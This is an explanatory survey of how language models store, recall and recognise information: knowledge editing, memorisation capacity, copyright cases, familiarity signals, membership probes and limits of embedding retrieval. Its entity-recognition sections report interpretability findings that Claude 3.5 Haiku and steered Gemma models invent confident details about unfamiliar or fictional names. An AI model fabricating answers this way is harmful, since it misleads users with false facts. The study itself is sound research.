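Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this success does not confirm the tracing results. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each of them at several layers. If editing works by changing the place where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing found the largest effect. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the one ROME normally edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone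 explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well the edits worked. At layer 6, the edits achieved 99% of the possible improvement on average, which leaves little variation to explain. But the average was also above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little of the fact. This is probably because all layers add to the same residual stream. An edited layer can write "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh "Seattle", wherever "Seattle" comes from.

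Hase and colleagues also tried a version of the editing task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise. The tracing results partly predicted whether these edits succeeded, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. Causal tracing can therefore show which activations carry a fact towards the answer, but neither tracing nor a successful edit identifies the weights that store it.

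### Reciting a text without being able to answer questions about it

People use "memory" to mean a model's ability to recite a passage or to answer questions about what the passage states. They sometimes also use it for general skills, such as reasoning, that the model learned from the same data. A model can have some of these abilities without the others.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving their date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on these biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with questions about the other half. Any correct answer had to come from a biography, because the models had never seen a question about that person.

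When each person had one biography, the models learned the texts almost perfectly and predicted the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time, but they answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) still failed after 1,350 passes through the data. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%.

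When the model had trained on single biographies, probes at various points in the text could not identify the employer much better than chance until the token just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned that somebody with a certain birth date, birthplace, university and subject works at Meta, rather than that Anya works at Meta. It could therefore complete her biography, but her name alone was not a sufficient cue. When the model had trained on varied biographies, the probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly right after the name. Consistent with this explanation, the only attribute the probes read fairly well with single biographies was the birth date, at 33%, which always came straight after the name.

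When the researchers included several varied biographies for each person in one group, the model also got better at answering questions about people who had only one. Mixing the questions with the biographies from the start of training also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy with one biography per person. Real training data is more like these successful cases, because it usually states well-known facts many times and in many ways. The experiments used small models, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that small models trained on these biographies store and use knowledge much as large ones do.

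Rote learning doesn't always have this result, though. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model that had already learned to use language. They had it memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, [X], as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then trained it briefly on 50 of the 100 pairs for each relation, using an ordinary question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Afterwards, it correctly answered 76% of questions about pairs it had seen only in the meaningless form. In a harder version, they trained it on a question about just one pair, repeated eight times, and it still got about three-quarters of the answers right when they worded the question differently.

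The two studies are compatible. In the pairs, only [X] separates the name from the answer, so the model has to use the name as its cue. In the single biographies, other facts come in between and can serve as the cue instead. Recall therefore seems to fail because the model learned the fact with a cue that later questions don't contain, not because of repetition itself.

### Separating recitation from reasoning

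In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues looked for a difference in the weights themselves. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, the error that training minimises. Curvature is high in a given direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the loss rise steeply.

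For a single memorised passage, some directions are very steep, because a small change along them can ruin the recitation. These directions differ from one passage to the next, so each has low curvature when averaged over a large amount of text. A mechanism that most texts rely on still has fairly high average curvature. The researchers therefore expected that removing the directions with low average curvature would damage recitation and leave general skills intact.

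Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so they approximated it for each weight matrix from two smaller tables,

A = average of a aᵀ and G = average of g gᵀ

where a is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the loss at its output. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then the curvature of the component u vᵀ is about λμ. They rewrote the matrices as sums of such components and deleted those with the smallest λμ. They did this in three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public.

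Before the edit, the model continued 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it managed only 3.4%. The other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from the weights | 74–86% |
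| Maths, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The gap between the second and third rows fits the evidence from retrieval heads that models use partly different components to recall from the prompt and from the weights. The model retained common facts better than rarer ones. Its accuracy on countries' largest cities changed little, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

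The damage to arithmetic is more surprising. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many sums, or may calculate them using directions in its weights that it rarely uses for other text. Their results are consistent with both explanations.

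The apparent improvements in logic also call for some caution. In one printed example, the edited model reaches the right answer for a logical expression that the original got wrong, but it misreads an "or" as an "and" and makes another mistake along the way. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Still, the order of the abilities in the table is good evidence that recitation and reasoning depend on partly separate directions in the weights, with facts and arithmetic somewhere in between.

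### How much the weights can hold

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training data verbatim when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in the data, and when the prompt includes more of that passage. To measure a model's total capacity, however, we need a way to count how many bits it has memorised.

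Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help. They define the amount that a trained model θ̂ has memorised of a text x as

H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

where θ is a reference model that represents general knowledge of such texts, and H is the number of bits needed to encode x with the help of the models after the bar. Subtracting general knowledge matters because a model can predict the end of a sum by working it out, without having seen it before.

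For random strings, there is no general knowledge to subtract. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to encode. If the trained model reduces this to 104 bits, it must have memorised 600 bits of the string. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on more and more random strings until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra digits store little.

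Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models store, rather than how much raw text. They trained models on invented facts about up to 20 million people and calculated the minimum information a model needs to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities, for instance, contains about 16 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so each date takes up the equivalent of about eight parameters.

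The models reached this figure only when each fact occurred 1,000 times in training. With 100 occurrences, the figure was about 1 bit. When the data contained seven times as much junk as useful text, and each useful fact occurred 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. Marking the start of each useful text with a special token raised this to half, apparently because the models learned which texts were worth storing.

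For a model with 8 billion parameters, the two estimates give

A model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) of raw memorised data, at 3.6 bits per weight. Its capacity for knowledge is smaller, at 2 bits per weight, which comes to 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes).

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but they measure different things and don't belong on one scale. Applying Morris and colleagues' figure to large models is also a long extrapolation, since the largest model in their table of capacities has only 6.86 million parameters. Estimates of how many parameters a model needs to store a given body of knowledge vary too. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites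 an estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to hold all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, after 100 passes through the data. Some of the difference may come from how often the models see each fact.

Even the higher capacity is tiny compared with the amount of training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. It can store 28.8 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't have memorised most of that text. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full and then relied more on general patterns.

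But a model doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly. If general knowledge of English lets it store a novel in 100 kilobytes, 3.6 gigabytes could hold 36,000 novels if it held nothing else. The limit on capacity therefore doesn't prevent a model from memorising a few thousand popular books.

### Do the weights contain copies?

Commercial models can reproduce long stretches of books. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported obtaining nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and large parts of it from two other companies' models, but very little from GPT-4.1. All of these models date from 2025.

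Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that the model's weights contained song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts, and that this was legally copying. A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' claim that Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI, was itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the judge found that the model did not store them. Both were first-instance rulings. The Munich decision was open to appeal, and Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. The cases involved different models, kinds of work and laws, so both rulings could be right.

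Morris and colleagues argue that producing a text doesn't prove that a model has memorised it, because a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string. This is a good objection if the prompt is long or has been tuned to produce a particular text. It is much weaker when a short prompt, such as a novel's opening sentence, leads the model to output pages of the book. The opening sentence and general knowledge of English don't contain enough information to determine the next chapter, so the rest of the information must come from the weights.

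The chapter still has no separate place in the weights, which are also used for many other texts. The weights contain enough information to regenerate some works but not others, and researchers can measure how much of a given work they contain. Those measurements can't settle whether information in this form legally counts as a copy.

### Giving facts a table of their own

Some newer designs store part of a model's knowledge in a separate lookup table. Memory layers, which researchers at Meta scaled up in 2024, replace some feed-forward layers with a much larger set of learned keys and values. While an ordinary feed-forward layer compares its input with every key, a memory layer takes a shortcut to find the few best matches and uses only those, so the table can grow without much extra computation.

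Engram, which DeepSeek published in January 2026, looks up stored vectors by address instead of searching for matching keys. A fixed formula converts the last two or three tokens of the text into the addresses of rows in a large table. The model adds the vectors from those rows to the residual stream, after a gate scales them based on the current context. For a common name such as "Alexander the Great", the model can look up a ready-made vector instead of assembling it over several layers. DeepSeek reported gains in reasoning as well as factual knowledge, and suggested that the table frees the early layers for other work. Because the addresses depend only on the tokens, a program can fetch the rows before the model needs them.

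In both designs, the tables contain vectors learned in training, not readable text. The tables make it easier to see which entries the model uses for a given input. However, unrelated phrases can share a row in Engram, and the rest of the network can still store facts in its ordinary weights.

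## How does a model tell the familiar from the new?

Someone on a train may be sure they have met another passenger before without remembering where. Psychologists call this familiarity. Remembering details of the earlier meeting, such as buying a bicycle from the passenger last spring, is called recollection. Either one can produce the right answer in a recognition test, which asks only whether an item is old or new. Patients like Jon pass some of these tests, and a common explanation is that their familiarity is largely intact. Psychologists still disagree about whether familiarity and recollection are separate processes or just weaker and stronger memories.

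The machine counterpart is a familiarity signal, an internal quantity that differs between known and new items but doesn't carry their details. In Hopfield's overloaded network, the speed at which units changed state was such a signal, but the network didn't use it. There is good evidence that language models have and use a familiarity signal for the names of people and things, but much weaker evidence that they register having seen a particular text.

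### Nearest match and summed match

Suppose a system has stored K items and can compute the similarity s between a new item and each of them, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. It could measure familiarity in two simple ways:

nearest match: F = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s_K
summed match: F = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K

In both cases, the system answers "old" if F is above some threshold.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose the system has stored four holiday photographs. A slightly faded copy of one of them has similarities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the four, while a new photograph of a similar beach has a similarity of 0.5 to each. The copy is more familiar if the system uses the nearest match (0.9 against 0.5), but the new photograph is more familiar if it uses the summed match (2.0 against 1.2).

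Sharpening the similarities before adding them, for example by cubing them, reduces the disagreement. With cubing, the copy scores 0.738 and the new photograph 0.5. Dense associative memories use the same method to reduce interference.

The rules also need different kinds of storage. To find the nearest match, a system has to compare the item with each memory separately. A summed match can work with memories that share the same weights, as in Hopfield's network, whose energy depends on the sum of the squared overlaps with its stored patterns. Familiarity that comes from a language model's weights might therefore behave more like a summed match, but this is only a guess based on how the memories are stored.

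Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images*, used the nearest match to predict when people say they have seen a picture before. In the experiments they drew on, people looked at a long sequence of pictures and reported when one came up again. The model represents each picture as a point, using the features of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. The points are noisy, and each stored point also drifts at random, so an older memory has usually moved farther from where it began. When a new picture appears, the model computes

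δ = the distance from the new picture's point to the nearest stored point

and answers "seen" if δ is below a threshold. Each person has their own threshold and rate of drift, and everybody shares the model's other four parameters.

On the dataset with the longest delays, up to about 300 days, the model predicted 77% of people's individual answers correctly. A simple baseline, which was given whether each picture was a repeat and predicted the most common answer for that case, was correct for 69%. On the other three datasets, the model and the baseline were almost equal, although the model had to infer which pictures were repeats. The model also made human-like mistakes on a set of photographs of materials. For each 0.1 increase in a new picture's similarity to the closest earlier one, both people and the model were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to mistake it for a repeat.

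When Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's features with ones that describe contrast or simple shapes, the model's predictions got worse. This suggests that people recognise photographs mainly by what they show rather than by low-level details of their appearance. It is less clear that people use the nearest match, because the main comparisons varied how the model encodes and forgets pictures but not how it matches them. A new picture with one close neighbour often has several, so a model that summed the matches might predict the false alarms about as well.

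### Old/new tests on a language model

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a recognition test that separates the two rules better. They gave the model a list of 980 pairs, each linking an invented object to an invented location, and then had it classify 1,960 test pairs as old or new. Half of the test pairs came from the list, and the other half recombined the same objects and locations, so every name was familiar and only the combination could be new.

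The researchers varied the fan, which is the number of pairs on the list that contain a given object or location. They repeated the test five times with new names. To see what the two matching rules predict, we can count the similarity between two pairs as 1 if they share both names and 0.5 if they share one. With a fan of n, a recombined pair shares one name with 2n pairs on the list. A studied pair matches itself completely and shares one name with 2(n − 1) others. (Without squaring, the summed match would be n for both and could not tell them apart.)

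| | Studied, fan 1 | Recombined, fan 1 | Studied, fan 20 | Recombined, fan 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest match | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of squared matches | 1 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 answered "old" | 97.0% | 16.9% | 98.8% | 52.5% |

The nearest match predicts that the fan makes no difference. The summed match predicts that a higher fan makes both kinds of pair seem more familiar, which is what happened. But a summed match with a fixed threshold would accept nearly every recombined pair at a fan of 20, whereas GPT-4.1 rejected almost half, so the model must also have kept some information about which object went with which location. Cao and colleagues likewise attribute the errors to the familiarity of the recombined parts rather than to loss of the studied pairs.

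The errors were not just a growing readiness to answer "old". A standard measure of how well somebody can tell old from new, whatever their bias, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It fell from about 2.8 at a fan of 1 to about 2.2 at a fan of 20. False alarms also rose during the test itself, from 13% among the earliest questions to 65% among the last. The earlier questions remained in the prompt, so the same names kept accumulating there.

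In another experiment, models were given a list of words such as "thread", "pin" and "eye", then tested on words that included "needle", which is related but was not on the list. People often claim to remember such words. GPT-4.1 called them old 11.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% for other new words. Cao and colleagues regard this as highly consistent with the human effect, but the difference is small, and the two smaller models they tested, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, never called the related words old.

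### Names a model knows

In these tests, the studied items were in the prompt, so the model could access them through its key-value cache. A model that recognises "LeBron James" with no earlier mention in the prompt has to rely on its weights. Ferrando and colleagues studied this case using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to complete facts about each one, such as a player's place of birth. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

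They then looked at the activation at the last token of each name and checked which directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary were active. For each direction, the separation score for known entities is

s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

A direction that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85 for known entities. The score for unknown entities subtracts the known percentage from the unknown one. To find signals that work across all four types of entity, rather than just for films, for example, the researchers took each direction's lowest score across the four types and chose the direction with the highest such score.

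In the smaller Gemma, the scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9. The best "unknown" direction was active on the invented player Wilson Brown and on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song titled "Turquoise Submarine". Familiar parts therefore didn't make the whole name familiar, whereas they did in many of GPT-4.1's mistakes with recombined pairs. On 283 song titles from after the models were trained, the "unknown" directions were active more often and the "known" ones less often. A later analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, used a related tool and found such features spread over layers 4 to 10 of the smaller Gemma.

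Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the chat version of Gemma uses these signals by asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. When they pushed its activations along the "unknown" direction, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of them, for example by replying that it lacked the information. The same push made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Pushing along the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

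These pushes were about twice as long as the residual stream's own vector, so they could have put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, and the model refused far less often. They had found the directions in the version without chat training, so chat training seems to have attached refusals to a signal that already existed.

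The familiarity signal also seems to influence retrieval, as well as whether the model answers. The upper-layer attention heads that extract facts from a name attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Pushing a known name's representation along the "unknown" direction made these heads attend to it less, and pushing along the "known" direction had the opposite effect.

The experiments can't fully separate familiarity from knowledge, though. The researchers counted an entity as "known" if the model could recall facts about it, but the names of such entities usually also appeared often in training. A better test would use names that appear often in training but with hardly any facts attached.

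### Refusal as the default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. By default, a group of active features leads the model to say it doesn't know. When the model recognises a name, "known entity" features suppress this response, and the model can answer. An unfamiliar name doesn't activate the "known entity" features, so the model defaults to saying it doesn't know.

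This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but hasn't learned the answer. Suppose a minor novelist's name appears in hundreds of festival programmes in the training data, but almost no text mentions her books. The name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal. If someone then asks for the title of her first novel, the model has no title to recall but still has to write something, so it produces a plausible one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that many confident errors arise this way.

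The error begins with a false alarm, the term in recognition tests for judging a new item to be familiar. Requiring a stronger familiarity signal before the refusal switches off would prevent some of these errors, but the model would also refuse more questions it could have answered. No threshold avoids both errors unless the signal perfectly separates the questions the model can answer from those it can't.

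Gemma may work somewhat differently. Pushing along the "known" direction prevented only a few refusals, when it should have prevented most if recognition simply switched off a default refusal in Gemma too. Removing the "unknown" direction had a much larger effect, which suggests that a signal of unfamiliarity helps to switch refusal on in Gemma.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact it is asked for. Ferrando and colleagues found another direction, active just before the answer, that partly distinguished questions the model went on to get right from ones it got wrong. Its AUROC was 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind gets a higher value than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In ordinary text, the direction responded to phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a statement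 that a fire's cause is still under investigation.

### Does a model register that a text was in its training data?

Training on a text usually raises the probability a model assigns to it, so an outsider can sometimes work out which texts were in the training data by checking those probabilities. That doesn't show that the model has an internal signal for texts it has seen before. Dai, Hu and colleagues looked for such a signal in *From Representation to Readout* (2026) by fitting linear probes to the activations at each layer.

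The best probe had an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen2-7B on a set of Wikipedia texts. For Tulu 3, a model whose training data is public, the researchers compared texts from its later training with texts held out of it. The highest scores were 0.553 for multilingual instructions and 0.605 for chatbot conversations. As controls, they used probes with shuffled labels and a classifier that used only word statistics and other surface features. They report that the classifier scored well below 0.78.

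The higher score is still weak evidence, because all the Wikipedia texts from the training data date from before a cutoff and all the others from after it. The probe may be detecting how recent a text is. The text-only classifier can pick up obvious signs of date, such as the names of new products, but it has no information about which events the training data covered. The model's activations might reflect that a text describes something missing from that data, even if the text uses ordinary words. The probe would then be detecting unfamiliar content, not whether the model had seen that particular text. The much lower scores for Tulu 3 fit this explanation, though the model and the stage of training also differ.

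Dai and colleagues avoided the problem of dates by dividing competition maths problems at random and training Tulu 2 on one part. Probes meant to identify the problems in the training set scored between 0.29 and 0.55 before the training, depending on the layer, and between 0.30 and 0.55 after it. Using the probability the model assigned to each text worked somewhat better, scoring 0.61. Each run used only 64 problems, so the probes could easily have missed a weak signal.

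Dai and colleagues then measured something more detailed, namely how well the activations at each layer predict a text's next token. They compared three probabilities for the token that actually comes next: p₀, from the overall frequency of tokens; p_probe, from a linear probe; and p_lens, from the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step. Their scores are

decodable information: D = average of ln(p_probe / p₀)
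used information: U = average of ln(p_lens / p₀)

If p₀ is 1%, p_probe is 20% and p_lens is 5%, then D is about 3.0 and U is about 1.6. The difference of 1.4 is information that the probe can find but the model's final step does not yet express at that layer. The name "used" overstates what U measures, because the logit lens only reads an activation.

To isolate the effect of having seen a text, the researchers measured how much each score changed during further training, then subtracted the change for texts outside the training set from the change for texts in it. When they trained the model directly on written solutions, both D and U rose more for the solutions it had seen. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reconstructing texts, the change in U in the final layer was 0.18 to 0.20 higher for texts in the training set than for the others, while D showed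 no comparable difference. This training lowered U overall but lowered it less for the texts in the training set, so the difference doesn't mean the model had become better at expressing them.

These scores measure a trace that helps the model predict the text, which is closer to recall than to recognition. A model could get better at continuing a passage without any signal that marks the passage as seen before.

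Training can also affect behaviour without leaving the usual statistical trace. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on 640 maths problems with a reward that depended almost entirely on whether the final answer was correct. They tested it on 64 of these problems and 64 held-out ones. The probability of the written solutions did not distinguish the two groups, with a score of 0.494, but the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the practised problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. The resulting gap of 8.2 points has a wide margin of error, from 0.8 to 15.9, and comes more from the decline on held-out problems than from the improvement on practised ones.

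### Familiar kinds of content

A model can also find an item familiar because it has learned about things of that kind, without a trace of the particular item. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in image classifiers. They added a small set of trainable weights, an adapter, to a frozen network and trained it on a batch of images. They then measured the size of the change,

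E = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

where W is the existing weight matrix and ΔW is what the adapter adds to it. A small E means that the network needed little adjustment, so it presumably already had suitable features.

Arazzi and Nocera compared images from the training set with new images of the same class, such as other photographs of aeroplanes. In three types of network, E was about the same for both, but higher for images from categories the networks had never learned. They conclude that their measure detects familiarity with a kind of content, not memory of a particular image. In this respect, it behaves like a summed match, since a new aeroplane resembles thousands of training images about as closely as an old one does.

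However, the networks did retain traces of particular images. In networks that memorise their training data, the size of the error alone separated training images from new ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00. Another of the researchers' adapter measures, which compares training on correct and shuffled labels, also distinguished batches containing training images on the same dataset, scoring 0.94 to 0.98. This result is hard to reconcile with their claim that stored instances add nothing to the adapter's geometry, although the two adapter measures may respond to different properties.

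The results show that a system can treat an item as familiar based on its kind alone, so a familiarity signal by itself is not evidence that the item was in the training data. However, the results don't rule out traces of individual texts in language models.

### Recognising its own output

In one case, a model responds differently to a text because the text is typical of what it would write itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then gave every model all the answers to read. At each token, they measured the entropy of the model's prediction for the next one,

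H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of all possible tokens. A low value means that the model is confident about what comes next. Each model was more confident when it read its own answers than when it read any other model's. The comparison went both ways for every pair, so it wasn't just that one model wrote more predictable answers than the rest.

Llama 3.1 70B without chat training showed no such difference. Among chat models, the effect was roughly zero at 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 units of entropy at 70 billion. In OLMo 3, the effect first appeared after training on example conversations, and only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Further training on people's preferences extended it to text elsewhere.

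Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise. If the model gave a token probability p before reading it, the token's surprise is S = −ln p. When a model writes a text by sampling from its own predictions, S equals H on average. Text from another source often contains tokens that the model thought less likely. In an experiment that added one token at a time, the researchers found that the change in entropy, ΔH, followed approximately

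ΔH/H = a(S − H)/H + β

with a positive a, so an unexpectedly surprising token made the model less certain about the next one, and an unexpectedly predictable token made it more certain. In ordinary web text, β was close to zero. At the start of an assistant's reply, it was strongly negative, so the model became more confident even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

The model's activations also represent surprise. Pushing them towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing them towards lower surprise reduced it. This is good evidence that the model uses the signal, although it doesn't explain the whole effect. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models often fail to identify their own writing when asked, because models use a different mechanism to report explicitly whether somebody else supplied the start of a reply.

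The model had no record of having written the answers it was reading. They were not in its training data, and it read them in a fresh run with a new key-value cache. Their familiarity came from how well they fitted the model's predictions. Memorised training text also fits those predictions well, so low surprise alone can't distinguish a passage the model has seen from one it could have written.

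## How do systems recall past inputs from an outside store?

An outside store keeps earlier inputs, which a program can search by their embeddings. The system needs the words saved with each embedding to recall an input, but it can recognise one from the embeddings alone.

### Training an embedding model

A typical text embedding model is a transformer that pools its token activations into one vector, for example by averaging them. According to *ctELM* (2026), this became practical for whole sentences with contrastive learning. Researchers collect pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and train the model to move the vectors of each pair closer together and push other vectors away.

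The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each question, training minimises

L = −ln( exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(s_B/τ)] )

where s₁ is the question's similarity to its own passage, s₂ to s_B are its similarities to the passages of the other questions in the same batch, and τ determines how strongly the best match dominates. This loss is called InfoNCE. In a batch of 512 pairs, each question has one right passage and 511 wrong ones, and nobody has to label the wrong ones.

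If the similarities are 0.8 for the right passage and 0.6 and 0.1 for two wrong ones, and τ = 0.1, the softmax turns them into shares of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. Training mostly raises the first similarity and lowers the second, so the model learns mainly from wrong passages that score close to the right one. The third passage has little effect because its share is already near zero.

### Recognising a face and recalling a message

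Face recognition can work with vectors alone. FaceNet, which Google researchers published in 2015, turns a photograph of a face into a vector of 128 numbers. They trained it on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, so that the vectors for the same person would be closer to each other than to the third by a fixed margin. To check somebody's identity, a system computes the distance between the new vector and a stored one and accepts the person if the distance is below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system reject the right person less often but accept more strangers.

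This is recognition without recall, because the system doesn't produce the earlier photograph or anything about the occasion when somebody took it. It can give the person's name only if somebody saved it with the vector.

Now suppose an assistant's store contains three messages from old conversations, and the user asks how to get to Orrin. Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more, but three are enough to show the calculation. Let the question's vector be (2, 2, 1):

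| Saved message | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| The Orrin ferry stops running on the ninth of October. | (2, 1, 2) | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Orrin castle is closed for repairs. | (1, 2, −2) | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| My sister's birthday is in May. | (1, −2, 2) | 0 |

Every vector here has length 3, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 9. The program therefore ranks the ferry message first and passes on its text, which contains the date. Ranking by distance would give the same order, because for vectors of length 1

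‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

This program returns whole messages, whereas an attention head would return a weighted mixture of what it found. For large stores, programs use approximate methods that avoid comparing the query with every vector.

### How many combinations a vector can separate

Suppose each embedding is a single number, three documents are at 1, 2 and 3, and the program ranks them by distance from the query. Documents 1 and 3 cannot both rank above document 2, because a query at 2 or below is closer to document 2 than to document 3, and a query at 2 or above is closer to document 2 than to document 1. No amount of training would help with a question whose right answers are documents 1 and 3. If each embedding has two numbers, the documents can be the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the two corners closest to a query halfway between them rank first.

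Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general limit. They assume that any set of k documents out of n may be the right answer to some query. There must also be a margin m, so that right documents score at least m and wrong ones at most −m. If all vectors have length 1 and consist of d numbers, then

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/m)

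where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets.

The proof compares volumes. If two queries have different right answers, at least one document scores m or more for one query and −m or less for the other. The two query vectors must therefore be at least 2m apart, so balls of radius m around all the query vectors don't overlap. These balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + m. In d dimensions, at most (1 + m)ᵈ/mᵈ = (1 + 1/m)ᵈ of them can fit, and taking logarithms gives the formula. For any fixed number of dimensions and margin, a large enough collection will contain sets that no query can return.

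The first version of the paper used a different proof, without a margin. Weller and colleagues still consider it correct, but it gives a much weaker limit that depends only on k, the number of documents to return. With unlimited precision, 2k + 1 numbers are enough to return every set of k documents, however large the collection, so five numbers are enough for pairs. But for pairs among 50,000 documents, the known construction guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻²⁰ between right and wrong scores, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

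Even with a margin, the required vector length is fairly small. For every set of 100 documents out of 50,000, with a margin of 0.05, the formula requires at least 236 numbers per vector. That margin is about the largest possible for sets of that size, and the models that Weller and colleagues tested have between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers per vector. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that the length needed for the best margins grows only in proportion to k ln(n/k), for sets of k documents out of n. For small sets, going from a million documents to a trillion roughly doubles the length needed.

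### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT that requires systems to retrieve many different combinations of documents. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes. The 1,000 queries are simple questions such as "Who likes quokkas?", and each has two right answers. All the answers come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. A smaller version contains only those 46 people's documents.

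Six models that produce one vector per document did badly, including ones that score well on standard tests. Promptriever was the best of them.

| System | Share of right answers in the first 100 results, 50,000 documents | Share of right answers in the first 2 results, 46 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini embedding model | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 embedding model | 4.8% | 19.0% |
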